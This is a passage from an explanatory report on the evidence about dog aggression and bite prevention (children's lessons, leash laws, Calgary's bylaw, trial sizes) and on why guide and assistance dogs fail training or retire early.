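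The first half of that conclusion is sound, but the pattern doesn't rule out a general tendency to aggression. If a third of the dogs that threatened visitors also threatened people on walks, about three-quarters of the dogs that were aggressive in either situation would be aggressive in only one. Yet a dog that threatened visitors would be about 12 times as likely as other dogs to threaten people on walks. The sample is also far from typical, since only 27% of the questionnaires came back, about half of them from people at dog shows. In addition, the definition of aggression grouped barking with biting.

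Owners can misreport both their dogs' behavior and their own. In the 2001 household study, more than 500 owners reported on a questionnaire that their dog had bitten a family member, but interviewers identified 227 whose dogs actually had. Many of the other dogs had only mouthed someone. In Denver, the official bite report confirmed a current license for just 44% of the biting dogs whose owners claimed one. Owners' answers about hitting or chaining a dog deserve at least as much doubt.

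The largest recent study of early adversity also relies on owners' memories. Espinosa and colleagues asked about seven kinds of bad experience, including abuse, serious injury, time in a shelter and attacks by other animals. Dogs that had one before six months of age averaged 1.93 on a five-point aggression scale, and the others averaged 1.82. This effect accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in aggression, though the researchers call it substantial. In a pair of otherwise similar dogs, one from each group, the dog with the bad start would be more aggressive only about 55% of the time.

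Adversity in the first six months was more strongly associated with aggression than adversity later in life, which fits the idea of a sensitive period. The researchers counted only events that owners were sure of and could date, to limit guesswork about a rescue dog's past. The direction of cause is still unclear, because two of the seven experiences were physical punishment and long periods on a chain, and an owner might resort to either with a puppy that already growled.

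### Neutering

In Denver, unneutered dogs had 2.6 times the odds of biting. In Finland, Mikkola and colleagues dropped neutering from their statistical model because it did not improve the model enough, and Espinosa and colleagues found no significant association between neutering and aggression. *Risk factors associated with stranger-directed aggression in domestic dogs* (Flint, Coe and colleagues, 2017) found that neutered males were among the dogs with the greatest odds of aggression toward strangers.

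People who favor neutering can argue that it removes the source of male hormones, and that the Denver study is the only one of these studies to count bites that needed treatment. They can add that the surveys mostly pick up growling, which may have different causes. Skeptics can reply that the Denver result reflects the kind of owner who neglects to neuter or license a dog. They can also cite the Finnish study of fearfulness, in which fearful dogs were more often neutered. If neutering makes some dogs more fearful, it could make them more likely to bite.

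Both sides of the neutering question have trouble with reverse causation. An unneutered dog may be a sign of a careless owner where almost everyone neuters their pets, while a neutered dog may be one whose owner hoped surgery would cure bad behavior where few people do. Neutering could then look protective in one country and harmful in another without affecting aggression in either. The effect could also differ by sex. Gershman and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that neutering reduces aggression in males but that neutered females may bite more than unneutered ones. Randomly assigning dogs to surgery would settle much of this, but none of these studies did so.

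### Punishment in training

According to Positively, Casey and colleagues found that aggression toward strangers was about twice as common among dogs trained with punishment as among other dogs, and aggression toward the family about three times as common. In one study reviewed by Baslington-Davies and colleagues, dogs trained only with rewards had a fifth of the odds of aggression of other dogs (0.04 to 0.95). The odds ratio was 0.7 for dogs whose owners combined rewards with consistent punishment and 1.85 when the punishment was inconsistent, but neither differs clearly from 1. The reviewers suggest that unpredictability may be the cause, since a dog becomes frustrated when it can't tell what will bring reward or punishment.

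Punishment could cause aggression by frightening the dog, but owners could also punish dogs because they are already aggressive. The second explanation is enough to account for ratios like these. If punishment had no effect on aggression, but 20% of owners of calm dogs and 40% of owners of aggressive dogs used it, the odds ratio would be 2.7. Another study in the review found that punishment was more common among dogs that had bitten repeatedly than among dogs that had bitten once, but every bite gives the owner a new reason to punish.

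The Denver study found the opposite. Owners had pinned the dog on its back or lifted it by its chain in 3% of the biting cases and 8% of the non-biting ones, an odds ratio of 0.3 (0.1 to 0.9). Only 19 dogs in the study had been treated this way, so this is weak support for harsh discipline, but it shows that the association between punishment and aggression isn't universal. The University of Bristol describes reward-based methods as humane and effective for treating aggression, so an owner who gives up punishment still risks little, even if it turns out to be harmless.

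### Are owners the cause?

The surveys offer little support for the popular claim that bad owners, and not dogs, cause aggression. In Finland, the odds of aggression were 1.21 times as high for a first-time owner's dog (1.06 to 1.37) and 1.23 times as high for an only dog (1.09 to 1.39). Both ratios are smaller than the one for being male. In *Owner perceived differences between mixed-breed and purebred dogs*, 13 characteristics of dogs and owners together explained 15.4% of the variation in problem behavior. Training contributed the most, at 6.3%, but good behavior may partly lead to training, since people enjoy training a dog that behaves well.

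These figures probably understate how much people's treatment of dogs affects aggression. Mikkola and colleagues adjusted for fearfulness, so if an inexperienced owner makes a dog fearful and the fear makes it aggressive, the ratio for owner experience leaves out most of that effect. Surveys also attract owners who are willing to answer questions about their dogs, and few of them leave a dog alone in a yard all year. Owners had kept about three-quarters of the American dogs that killed someone away from regular, positive contact with people. Bad treatment could matter a great deal in such cases and still explain little of the variation in aggression among ordinary pets.

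Some of the better evidence for an owner effect comes from families who raise puppies for guide-dog programs, because they don't choose the puppies' breeding. Baslington-Davies and colleagues report that dogs raised by people who had raised at least five puppies before had 0.29 times the odds (0.16 to 0.44) of aggression toward the household that dogs raised by beginners had. Experienced raisers may also be less likely to call a grumble aggression, but a difference that large is hard to explain by labeling alone.

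Bites depend on both the dog and its owner. Genetic differences affect how dogs behave, and a puppy that changes homes at eight weeks has already spent more than half of its socialization period with the breeder. But an owner who did nothing to cause a dog's fear can still prevent a bite by shutting the dog in another room when visitors come.

### Predicting one dog's risk

A factor can be associated with aggression across thousands of dogs and still be of little use for predicting whether one dog will be aggressive. The Finnish model combined age, sex, fearfulness, breed, size, the owner's experience and the presence of other dogs. Given one aggressive dog and one peaceful dog, it would rate the aggressive one as the greater risk 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers left out all the dogs with middling behavior,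 which are the hardest to classify. *Comparison of behavioural tendencies between “dangerous dogs” and other domestic dog breeds* (Hammond, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) describes the ability to predict which dogs will be aggressive as very limited.

A dog's behavior at home may not help much in predicting whether it will bite an outsider either. In Denver, 11% of the dogs that bit an outsider had previously bitten a household member, compared with 10% of the dogs that had never bitten an outsider.

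Animal shelters often test dogs directly, for example by taking away the food bowl with an artificial hand, showing the dog a child-sized doll or making a sudden noise. Hogue and colleagues report that these tests have very limited value for predicting how a dog will behave after adoption. Shelters often devise their own versions without checking that they work, and the same dog can behave differently in different test settings. Some dogs that are aggressive in daily life stay calm during a test.

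Even a much better test would make many mistakes, because serious biting is rare. The table shows a hypothetical group of 10,000 dogs and a test that catches 80% of future serious biters and wrongly fails 20% of the other dogs.

| Dogs that will bite seriously | Correctly failed | Wrongly failed | Share of failed dogs that would bite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 1,800 | 31% |
| 1% | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |
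| 0.1% | 8 | 1,998 | 0.4% |

The bottom row is plausible, since at the American rates given earlier, about one dog in 560 to 820 puts somebody in hospital over a twelve-year life. Shelter dogs may be riskier than average, but even if 1% of them were dangerous and the test wrongly failed only 5% of harmless dogs, six out of seven failures would be mistakes. The test would also pass a fifth of the dangerous dogs. Some shelters use the results to decide which dogs to kill, but a failed test is a better reason to watch a dog for longer, or to choose its new home carefully, than to put it down.

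Hogue and colleagues propose a different approach, structured professional judgement, which is borrowed from the assessment of violent offenders. A trained assessor works through a fixed list of risk factors supported by research, decides how far each one applies, and forms an overall view and a plan for reducing the risk. The list includes some factors that can change, such as untreated pain or the people in the home, and some that can't, such as a previous bite. The method suits dogs because many are aggressive in only one situation. It would also improve on current practice in British courts, where anyone can act as an expert on a dog's dangerousness without training in risk assessment or a standard method.

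To build such a tool, researchers would first define the outcome, which Hogue and colleagues want to be any bite to a person, but not growls or knocks. They would then review the evidence, use it to agree on a list of factors and write guidance on how to judge each one. Finally, they would test whether different assessors agree about the same dog and whether their ratings predict bites over a set period.

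No version of this method exists yet for dogs. Psychologists have validated it for human violence, where it predicts about as well as fixed statistical formulas. That is encouraging for the format, but a dog version would have to draw on the same disputed findings about neutering, punishment and early life. Of 37 factors that rehoming staff thought important when screening adopters, only four had evidence linking them to human safety.

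Predicting any bite is easier than predicting serious injury because bites are far more common, but a high score would be a poor guide to whether the dog is likely to maim someone. Predictions will also be hard to validate because owners may act on them. If an assessor rates a dog as high-risk and the owner muzzles it, the dog may never bite, so the correct warning will look like a false alarm.

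## Whether education and owner rules prevent bites

Nobody can reliably identify the dogs that will bite, so most prevention programs try to change people, by teaching children how to act near dogs or by making owners control their dogs. A program might teach a child more about dogs, make the child act more safely near them, or reduce the child's chance of being bitten. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others, though people often treat it as if it did. A six-year-old can say that you shouldn't hug a sleeping dog and still hug one that afternoon, and a dog can bite a careful child who runs past it. Most trials have measured knowledge, a few have measured behavior, and hardly any research has counted bites.

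### Lessons for children

The best evidence that a lesson changes behavior comes from a Sydney trial, *Preventing dog bites in children* (Chapman, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), which randomly assigned four primary schools to a 30-minute lesson and four to none. The 346 children were seven or eight years old. In the lesson, a handler with a dog taught children to recognize angry and frightened dogs, to ask permission before patting one, to protect themselves if a dog knocked them over, and to leave even a familiar dog alone while it ate or slept.

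Seven to ten days later, the children went out to play and found a docile Labrador tied up in the school grounds. Its owner stood five meters away, disguised as a tradesman, while a hidden camera filmed for ten minutes. In the schools without the lesson, 118 of 149 children (79%) patted the dog, compared with only 18 of 197 (9%) in the schools that had the lesson. Those 18 patted it furtively or after watching it for some time.

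The effect is large but less certain than the number of children suggests. Children in a playground copy one another, so testing 346 children in groups at eight schools provides much less information than testing each child separately. *Education of children and adolescents for the prevention of dog bite injuries* (Duperrex, Blackhall and colleagues, 2009), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, adjusted for this by treating the trial as equivalent to one with about 13 children. On that basis, the lesson could have reduced the risk of patting the dog by anywhere from 3% to 98%.

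That adjustment may be too large. It depends on how alike children in the same school were, which the reviewers put at 0.59 on a scale where 1 means identical. If they calculated this across all eight schools, most of the similarity could be due to the lesson. A split of 79% to 9%, with no other differences between schools, would give about 0.53.

It is less clear that behavior like patting a tethered Labrador leads to bites. In the Philadelphia interviews, most children aged seven and over had not been interacting with the dog that bit them. If a fifth of bites at this age followed an approach to a strange dog, a lesson that cut those approaches by 88%, as the Sydney lesson did, would prevent about 18% of bites, provided the effect lasted. Chapman and colleagues did not retest the children after the first ten days.

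Lessons for younger children have mostly changed what they know. In a study of 70 children aged three to five, Lakestani and Donaldson (2015, *Dog Bite Prevention*) taught some of them to read dogs' behavior, and those children became better at judging a dog's emotional state. Shen and colleagues (2017, *Interventions to Educate Children About Dog Safety and Prevent Pediatric Dog-Bite Injuries*) pooled nine studies. *Pediatric patients with dog bites presenting to US children’s hospitals* summarizes their result as a moderate effect on knowledge, based on evidence that was poor overall. It also describes a safety video that improved test scores among children in an emergency department, though younger children were less likely to pass.

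The Blue Dog program is software about living safely with a family dog. Duperrex and colleagues had not finished assessing an early before-and-after study of it when they published their review. In a later randomized trial by Schwebel, Morrongiello and colleagues (2012), 76 young children used either the Blue Dog or a fire-safety program at home for three weeks. The Blue Dog group got better at recognizing risky situations but behaved no more safely with a live dog. *Evaluating a Website to Teach Children Safety with Dogs* (Schwebel, Li and colleagues, 2016) also assessed both knowledge and behavior, but the trial had only 69 children, far too few to measure an effect on bites.

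In *Child safety programs for primary school children decrease the injury severity* (2021), Kienesberger, Arneitz and colleagues credit a school program that began in Graz, Austria, in 2008 with making bites less severe. They compared children treated in 2014–2018 with those in their 2005 study. In the later group, 195 of 212 children with bites (92%) had minor injuries. But they had no comparison area without the program, and the share of minor injuries would also rise if parents began bringing in children with smaller wounds.

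National trends are also hard to interpret. The University of Liverpool's *Adult hospital admissions for dog bites triple in 20 years* quotes Tulloch saying that the problem grew in England "despite sustained education and preventative campaigns". The campaigns focused on children and on workers such as postal staff, and the whole increase in admissions was among adults. The campaigns might have prevented a similar rise among children or had no effect.

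### Advice to parents and owners

Small children can't be expected to manage a dog, so teaching the adults around them makes more sense in principle. A leaflet alone probably isn't enough. Duperrex and colleagues describe a trial of 192 kindergarten children in Melbourne, in which some parents received a leaflet, some children heard a 30-minute story with puppets, some families got both, and some got neither. Four weeks later, the children looked at ten photographs and said whether they would pat each dog. Only the groups that heard the story did clearly better than the group that got neither, which had shrunk to ten children after a class dropped out.

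Duncan-Sutherland, Lissaman and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review of dog bite prevention strategies*, examined 43 studies that measured bites or aggression. They concluded that intensive education for adults may be effective. They found the eight studies of dog training, two of them about police dogs, mostly too weak to support a conclusion. They also recommended moving away from teaching children, although only one study had found such teaching ineffective.

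Clinics can reach families when they are likely to listen. The children's waiting area at the Blackpool hospital has a sheet on safe play with dogs, according to Maduemem and colleagues. Vets can reach owners before anyone is hurt. Iarussi, Milelli and colleagues (2026), in *Small Animal Veterinarians’ Perceptions and Practices in Dog Aggression Prevention in Italy*, surveyed 1,088 vets between November 2025 and February 2026. Of these vets, 82% said they always told the owner about training or behavioral support when a dog behaved aggressively, and another 16% said they did so in severe cases. In homes with children, 82% said they checked whether anyone had taught the children how to behave around the dog.

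These figures probably make vets' conduct look better than it is, because the vets chose to take part and reported on themselves. Nobody asked owners what advice they remembered or followed. Only 13% of the vets had specific training in animal behavior.

Italian vets can also report a risky dog to the public veterinary service, but only 206 of the 1,088 (19%) had ever done so. More than 60% said they saw at least five aggressive dogs a year, or over 3,200 encounters a year in total. Of the vets who had never reported a dog, 45% had never thought it appropriate and 28% didn't know they could. Seventeen mentioned fear of losing the client. More than half of those who had reported a dog never learned what happened next. Almost all the vets favored compulsory courses for owners of dogs with known risk factors, but their support isn't evidence that such courses prevent bites.

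### Leashes, licenses and fines

Duncan-Sutherland and colleagues found the most encouraging results in 15 studies of dog-control laws, including leash rules, control of strays and fines. They concluded that such laws can reduce bites and that restrictions on all dogs work better than breed bans.

Enforcement also brings more bites to officials' attention, which makes its effect hard to measure. Clarke and Fraser found that Canadian municipalities that issued more tickets to owners generally recorded more bites. The few that issued the most tickets recorded far fewer bites than expected from this trend, which the researchers attribute to a real fall in bites. That is plausible, but two or three unusual municipalities among the 22 with bite rates could produce the same pattern. In New Zealand, *Study of dog control strategies* compared local measures with injury-insurance claims, which depend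 less on how active dog-control officers are, and found no clear relationship.

Leash laws, like muzzle rules, do little about bites at home. If stricter leash enforcement in Odense prevented a third of the bites in public places, total bites would fall by 9%. The University of Liverpool's *Mental trauma succeeds 1 in 7 dog related injuries, claims data suggest* describes unrestrained dogs in public as a major cause of injury, but its data come from the clients of one law firm. People are less likely to sue their own family, so the data probably underrepresent bites at home.

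### Calgary's owner rules

Campaigners against breed bans most often cite Calgary, in western Canada, as the alternative. Its Responsible Pet Ownership Bylaw of 2006 requires a license for every dog over three months old and a leash off the owner's property, except in designated areas. Fines rise with the seriousness of an attack, and a court can impose up to C$10,000. To encourage compliance, officers drive licensed strays straight home instead of to the shelter, and license holders have received discounts at local shops. In 2012, staff gave talks to 9,200 schoolchildren, and the city estimated that 89% of dogs had licenses.

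City of Calgary's *Information for Australian Parliament (Victoria)* gives the number of confirmed bites since 1985:

| Year | Confirmed bites | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 621 | 99 |
| 1995 | 366 | 49 |
| 2005 | 253 | 26 |
| 2006 (bylaw introduced) | 199 | 20 |
| 2008 | 145 | 14 |
| 2009 | 58 | 5 |
| 2012 | 203 | 18 |
| 2014 | 252 | 21 |

The rate had fallen by almost three-quarters in the two decades before the bylaw. It kept falling until 2009, but by 2014 it had returned to its 2006 level.

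The low point in 2009 may be partly due to a change in definition. According to the City of Calgary's *Dog owners reminded that with ownership comes responsibility* (2013), the city began grading incidents by severity that year and counting only bites that puncture the skin. Officers laid 98 dog-bite charges in 2009, more than the 58 bites recorded, though one bite can lead to several charges.

The National Canine Research Council's *The Responsible Pet Ownership Model* (2016) presents Calgary as a success through 2012 and argues that results worsened after the city moved away from education and licensing. But recorded bites more than tripled between 2009 and 2012, while the model was still in place. The city attributes that rise to better reporting, because it had publicized the issue and worked more closely with police and ambulance crews. If better reporting can triple the count in three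 years, changes in reporting could also account for much of the earlier fall.

RSPCA's *Taking the lead* calls Calgary's model very effective, citing a fall in bites between 2012 and 2022 and the views of people interviewed there. But Caffrey and colleagues counted more bites and threatening incidents toward people in 2016 (548) and 2017 (446) than in 2012 (325). They report that severe bites became less common. Their estimated share of incidents fell from 17% in 2012 to 12% in 2016, but because total incidents rose, this works out to about 55 severe bites in 2012 and 66 in 2016.

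This evidence doesn't show that the bylaw failed, and a city benefits from fewer strays and more traceable owners either way. As with breed bans, isolating the bylaw's effect on bites would require a comparison with a similar city without such rules and a measure that doesn't depend on residents calling officials, such as emergency visits. University of Calgary researcher Rock (2021) points out that the city didn't use health-service data on bites when it reviewed the bylaw that year.

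### Orders on individual dogs

Calgary also restricts individual dogs based on their behavior. Owners of a dog that repeatedly threatens people need a nuisance license. They must muzzle and leash it in public, keep it in a secure enclosure when it is outdoors at home, and hire a certified trainer. A dog that severely injures someone needs a "vicious animal" license, which adds further conditions.

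Such orders target dogs more fairly than a breed ban does, but they usually come after the first serious incident. The 2,165 Calgary incidents that Caffrey and colleagues analyzed involved 1,873 dogs. Stopping every dog from offending again after its first incident in those records would have prevented roughly 290 incidents, or 13%. Orders may already have prevented some repeat attacks, which would make their full benefit larger. They could also prevent a larger share of the worst bites, since 48% of the dogs that caused Level 4 or 5 bites in 2012–2014 had a history of aggression.

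Orders can also be expensive. In 2013, three hearings to have dogs declared vicious cost Calgary C$234,562, including sheltering the dogs. The city has since created an appeals board, partly so that dogs don't spend a year in a kennel awaiting a court decision.

Many restricted dogs might never have bitten again even without the restrictions, so a low rate of repeat bites among them wouldn't prove that the restrictions work. Researchers could run a better test in Calgary, where officers seize a dog after a single Level 4 bite to an adult but not normally after a single Level 3 bite. The difference can be a few millimeters of puncture depth, so researchers could follow dogs just above and just below that line.

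### How large a trial would have to be

About 6 children in 1,000 had a bite that needed medical attention in the 1994 American survey. Suppose a lesson reduced that by a third, to 4 in 1,000. The number of children needed in each group is approximately

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the yearly risks without and with the lesson, and 7.85 corresponds to the same 80% chance of detection and 5% significance level as in the breed-ban calculations. With risks of 0.006 and 0.004, each group needs about 19,500 children. Over a year, the trial would expect 117 treated bites in one group and 78 in the other.

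| Outcome counted over one year | Rate without the lesson | Fall to detect | Children needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bite | 13 per 1,000 | One-third | 18,000 |
| Treated bite | 6 per 1,000 | One-third | 39,000 |
| Treated bite | 6 per 1,000 | One-tenth | 494,000 |
| Emergency visit | 2 per 1,000 | One-third | 118,000 |

These totals assume that researchers assign each child separately. If they assign whole schools with 60 participating children each, even a slight similarity among children in the same school (0.01 on the scale used for the Sydney trial) raises the number needed from 39,000 to about 62,000 children, in more than 1,000 schools. Counting every bite would require fewer children, but parents would have to report the bites, and a lesson about dogs could change what parents notice and report.

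The 346 children in the Sydney trial would have had about two treated bites between them in a year. Duperrex and colleagues are right that there is no direct evidence that lessons reduce bites, but trials this small would not have detected a reduction even if lessons prevented a third of bites. The lack of evidence is a good reason to doubt anyone who promises a particular reduction, but it hardly justifies cancelling a half-hour lesson. Such a lesson could be worthwhile even if it prevented only a few bites, as long as parents don't supervise less because of it. Calgary's C$4.3 million enforcement budget needs stronger justification, though returning strays and handling other complaints provide some of it.

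A large enough trial is feasible where hospitals keep good records. Education officials could introduce a lesson in randomly chosen schools a year or two before the rest, then compare emergency visits for dog bites without interviewing families.

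## Guide and assistance dogs: who fails, when and why

Guide-dog schools choose a dog's parents, place it with a volunteer and train it for months, but they still release many dogs that don't meet their standard. Harvey, Craigon and colleagues (2017), in *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome*, followed 1,401 dogs in the UK charity Guide Dogs' program, all born within about a year. Of these, 816 (58%) qualified as guides. The charity withdrew 384 for behavior, 103 for health and 8 for both. It kept 74 for breeding and transferred 8 to other organizations, and another 8 died.

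### Breeding and the first weeks

Guide Dogs, the British program, keeps about 275 breeding females and 80 stud dogs, according to Whelan's (2016) thesis, *The Complexities of Guide Dog Partnerships*. Staff choose these dogs for health and temperament, using records that go back several generations. They also monitor each candidate's siblings, whose illnesses may point to a problem the candidate carries without showing it.

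A mother's care may also matter. *Characterizing Early Maternal Style in a Population of Guide Dogs* describes how mothers at The Seeing Eye, an American school, behaved during the first three weeks after birth. Bray, Sammel and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Maternal Investment, Temperament, and Cognition on Guide Dog Success*, found that puppies with more attentive mothers were more likely to fail, while puppies that had to work harder for milk because of how their mothers nursed were more likely to succeed. The mothering may not be the cause, since an anxious mother could both fuss over her puppies and pass on genes for anxiety. Schools also can't use the finding to choose within a litter, because littermates have the same mother.

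At six to eight weeks, British puppies take a behavior test with eight parts, such as following a person, playing with a toy and getting past obstacles. Guide Dogs aims to remove only 3% of puppies at this stage. That caution seems wise. When an American school tried the same test on 249 puppies, no part of it predicted which ones would succeed, according to Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Does a Standardized Test of Puppy Behavior Predict Guide Dog Success?*

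### Puppy raising

At seven weeks, each puppy moves in with a volunteer and stays until it is about 14 months old. The volunteer teaches it basic commands and takes it into shops, onto trains and among children and other animals. A supervisor visits every month or two to check the puppy's health and behavior. In 2013, Guide Dogs withdrew 352 dogs for behavior, or 27% of those that had entered puppy raising. Only 28% of these withdrawals came before formal training.

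Schools would save money, and spare some dogs a stressful few months, by spotting more failures earlier. Questionnaires are the most studied method. Duffy and Serpell (2012) used C-BARQ, a standard set of questions about a dog's everyday behavior, and found that volunteers' answers at 6 and 12 months predicted success at American schools. *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models* (Solomon, Shamis and colleagues, 2026) cites a later analysis of C-BARQ answers for more than 7,500 guide dogs, which predicted the outcome with 71% accuracy. That is less impressive than it sounds, because if 65% of the dogs had passed, predicting a pass for every dog would have been right 65% of the time.

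Harvey and colleagues had supervisors, not volunteers, answer 39 questions about each dog at 5, 8 and 12 months, and set score thresholds for marking a dog "at risk" or "safe". The at-risk mark caught 8.4% of the dogs that the charity later withdrew for behavior, and the safe mark picked out 8.5% of those that qualified. The paper reports a "specificity" of 84% for the at-risk mark and 85% for the safe mark. This probably means the share of marks that proved correct, because in the usual sense 84% would mean that the at-risk mark fell on a larger share of the good dogs than of the bad ones. If the marks were right that often, a supervisor could take an at-risk mark seriously, but it still missed more than 90% of the dogs withdrawn for behavior.

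Direct tests of older dogs have had mixed results. In *Test-retest reliability and predictive validity of a juvenile guide dog behavior test*, Harvey, Craigon and colleagues (2016) tested 93 puppies at five and eight months. A later paper describes that test as promising but perhaps too costly for regular use. *Factors influencing training success in guide dogs* reports that an assessment for young adults could not reliably predict which dogs would qualify.

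### Entry to formal training

The Israel Guide Dog Center assesses dogs when they return from their foster families. Trainers score each dog on a checklist of behaviors and add written comments. Solomon and colleagues analyzed 990 of these assessments. The center later used 314 of the dogs (32%) as guides or for breeding.

A statistical model that used mainly the checklist scores, when given one successful dog and one unsuccessful dog, ranked the successful one higher 73% of the time. But its predictions of whether each dog would succeed were right for 68.5% of dogs, compared with 68.3% for predicting that every dog would fail. The researchers then used a language model to turn the trainers' comments into numbers. Adding these raised the ranking figure to 83% and accuracy to 76%.

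Some of that improvement could be circular, because the center also uses this assessment to choose its breeding dogs, and the study counts those dogs as successes.

Earlier screening can lower a school's dropout rate without improving any of its dogs. With a cutoff that keeps 80% of the successful dogs, the Israeli model would reject 74% of the unsuccessful ones. The center would train about 425 dogs instead of 990, and the share that failed would fall from 68% to 41%. It would also have about 63 fewer guides and breeding dogs.

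### Formal training and matching

In Britain, dogs spend 16 to 18 weeks in early training. They learn to wait at curbs, turn left or right on command, and leave room for a person when walking around an obstacle. Advanced training takes another 10 weeks, followed by four to six weeks with the future owner. A manager watches the pair work on chosen routes before they qualify. Dogs in the 2017 study were 22 months old on average when they qualified.

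Most behavioral failures happen during training, typically when the dog is 12 to 18 months old, according to *Application of Survival Analysis and Multistate Modeling to Understand Animal Behavior*. Fear and distraction are common reasons. The British Veterinary Nursing Association gives the example of a dog that panics at the noise of a shop shutter closing, which could put its owner in danger. Behavior is the main reason for withdrawal in other countries too. *Concurrent and Predictive Criterion Validity of a Puppy Behaviour Questionnaire* reports that it accounts for 65.5% of withdrawals in the United States, 69.5% in Japan and 77.3% in Australia.

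Some dogs fail after doing well for months. *Understanding why guide dogs fail to meet their predicted qualification outcomes* (Jones, 2016) examined the records of 10 British dogs, including some whose results had surprised staff. When dogs unexpectedly failed, either a particular event had exposed a behavior problem that nobody had recognized, or staff had wrongly believed they had corrected a problem. The dogs that unexpectedly qualified had been well matched with their owners, and some had received extra training.

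Staff often commented on these dogs' "confidence", so Jones built an index from such remarks and compared 70 qualified dogs with 70 withdrawn ones. The qualified dogs scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Matching matters because the same dog can suit one person and not another. Instructors consider walking speed, height, home life and how much work the dog will have. A timid dog may work well in a village but struggle in a city center.

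### Why success rates differ between schools

Published success rates range from about a third to 70%, partly because schools start counting at different points and leave out different dogs. *Genetic evaluation of guide dogs in the UK* (Evans, 2015) reports that about 70% of the dogs Guide Dogs breeds become working guides, compared with 58% in the cohort described above. These two figures could easily describe the same performance, because the cohort's rate rises to 68% if we count only the dogs that either qualified or failed for behavior.

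The table adds figures from the AKC Canine Health Foundation's *The Effects of Early Life Experience on Working Dog Temperament and Cognition*, the Australian study *Better to Have Loved and Lost?*, and *Predictive Models of Assistance Dog Training Outcomes*, which covers an American charity for people with physical disabilities.

| Program | Counted from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Guide Dogs, UK, all dogs in the cohort | Birth | 58% |
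| Guide Dogs, UK, behavioral failures only | Birth | 68% |
| Working dogs in general (AKC Canine Health Foundation) | Birth | About 35% |
| The Seeing Eye, US | Entry to training | About 70% |
| Israel Guide Dog Center, breeding dogs included | Entry to training | 32% |
| Canine Companions, US, breeding dogs and medical releases excluded | Not stated | 43% |
| Australian guide dogs | Not stated | About 50% |

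The Seeing Eye's success rate, reported by Bray and colleagues, is more than twice the Israeli school's. Both count from entry to training, so different starting points can't explain all the variation in success rates. The Israeli study counts dogs that went on to other assistance work as unsuccessful, which lowers its rate. The two schools may also differ in their dogs, training or standards. The source of the dogs can matter too. *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs* estimates that programs release 50–70% of assistance dogs from training, and up to 80% of those from shelters.

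### After qualification

Whelan reports that 15–20% of British guide dogs retire within three years of qualifying, mostly because of their behavior. The thesis's data fit the lower end of that range. Of 4,657 partnerships that began between January 2009 and September 2014, 553 (12%) ended early when the dog was withdrawn, but many of the others had not yet lasted three years. If new partnerships began at a steady pace and the records stopped in September 2014, the data cover about three-quarters of the partnerships' first three years, and the full three-year rate would be near 16%.

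Caron-Lormier, Harvey and colleagues (2016), in *A New Metric for Quantifying the Relative Impact of Risk Factors*, followed 8,994 qualified British dogs to the end of their working lives:

| Outcome | Dogs | Share | Average working life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached normal retirement | 6,465 | 71.9% | 8.5 years |
| Withdrawn for behavior | 1,310 | 14.5% | 3.2 years |
| Withdrawn for health | 1,219 | 13.5% | 5.5 years |

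Together these dogs worked for about 65,700 years, with one behavioral withdrawal for every 50 dog-years. Fear or aggression ended the careers of 226 dogs, or one for every 290 dog-years. This category includes frightened dogs that threatened nobody, and some of the aggression may have been toward other dogs, so the figure isn't a bite rate.

Dogs withdrawn for fear or aggression had worked for 2.2 years on average, less than any other behavioral group. A companion paper, *Using the incidence and impact of behavioural conditions in guide dogs* (Caron-Lormier, Harvey and colleagues, 2016), also found that these problems tend to appear early, while training problems can develop at almost any age. Even so, a dog that has worked for 2.2 years is about four years old and has passed every test the school gave it. Behavioral withdrawals as a whole continue at a fairly steady rate from about age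 two to eight and a half, so a dog's behavior can't be taken for granted at any point in its career.

*An Investigation of the Complexities of Successful and Unsuccessful Guide Dog Matching* (Lloyd, Budge and colleagues, 2016) covers 118 partnerships reported by 50 handlers in New Zealand. In 43 of them, the dog went back to the school before retirement age. The reason was the dog's behavior in 26 cases, its health or another physical problem in 14, and the handler's situation in three. Overall, 36% of dogs went back, compared with 28% of first dogs. People whose dogs keep going back raise the overall rate because they have more partnerships to report.

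Only two of the 26 behavioral returns were for poor guiding. Nine were for how the dog behaved at home or in company, and six were for distraction by other dogs or aggression toward them. The rest were for working speed, capacity for work or trouble coping. Many returned dogs are matched with another person, so a failed partnership does not always mean the dog is unsuitable. *The End of the Partnership With a Guide Dog* (Lloyd, Budge and colleagues, 2021) reports that 23 dogs went back to the school after 77 partnerships ended, and the school matched 19 of them with someone else.

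Whelan studied six unsuccessful partnerships in detail and found that staff had recorded the eventual reason for each withdrawal before they matched the dog. In five cases the remarks went back to puppy raising. These records don't necessarily show that the schools could have predicted the failures, because plenty of successful dogs probably have similar remarks in their files. When Whelan combined training grades with scores for anxiety and adaptability in a larger sample, the result did not predict which partnerships would last. That sample included only 35 failures, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect.

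The owner's history was a better predictor of failure. Among people who had worked with a guide dog before, about 12% of new partnerships failed if an earlier dog had retired prematurely, compared with 9% if none had.

### What a dropout rate measures

If 100 dogs enter a program, half qualify, and 15–20% of those 50 retire within three years, 40 to 43 are still working at that point. The school has stopped 50 dogs before anyone relied on them, and another 7 to 10 have left after qualifying. In the British figures, the charity withdraws about 27 of every 100 dogs born for behavior before they qualify and about 8 afterwards, so it also catches most behavioral failures, roughly three in four, before the dogs qualify.

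The dropout rate alone can't show whether a school has strict standards or produces few suitable dogs. Suppose two schools each take in 100 dogs and pass 50. At the first school, 20 of the 100 dogs would be unsafe guides. Its strict tests remove 19 of them along with 31 sound dogs, so one of the 50 dogs it passes is unsafe. At the second school, 50 would be unsafe guides. Its tests remove 45 of them along with 5 sound dogs, so five of the 50 dogs it passes are unsafe. Both schools have a dropout rate of 50%, but a blind person who gets a dog from the second school is five times as likely to get an unsafe one.

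For safety, the failure rate that matters is the one among dogs that passed their training. One international comparison of schools came close to measuring it by counting the dogs still working a year after they finished training. According to *Spotlight on Assistance Dogs*, the researchers considered this more important than whether a dog completed the program. But a failure rate based on this count includes dogs that stopped working because they fell ill or didn't suit their owners, and it misses dogs that make dangerous mistakes but keep working.

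### Refusing an unsafe command

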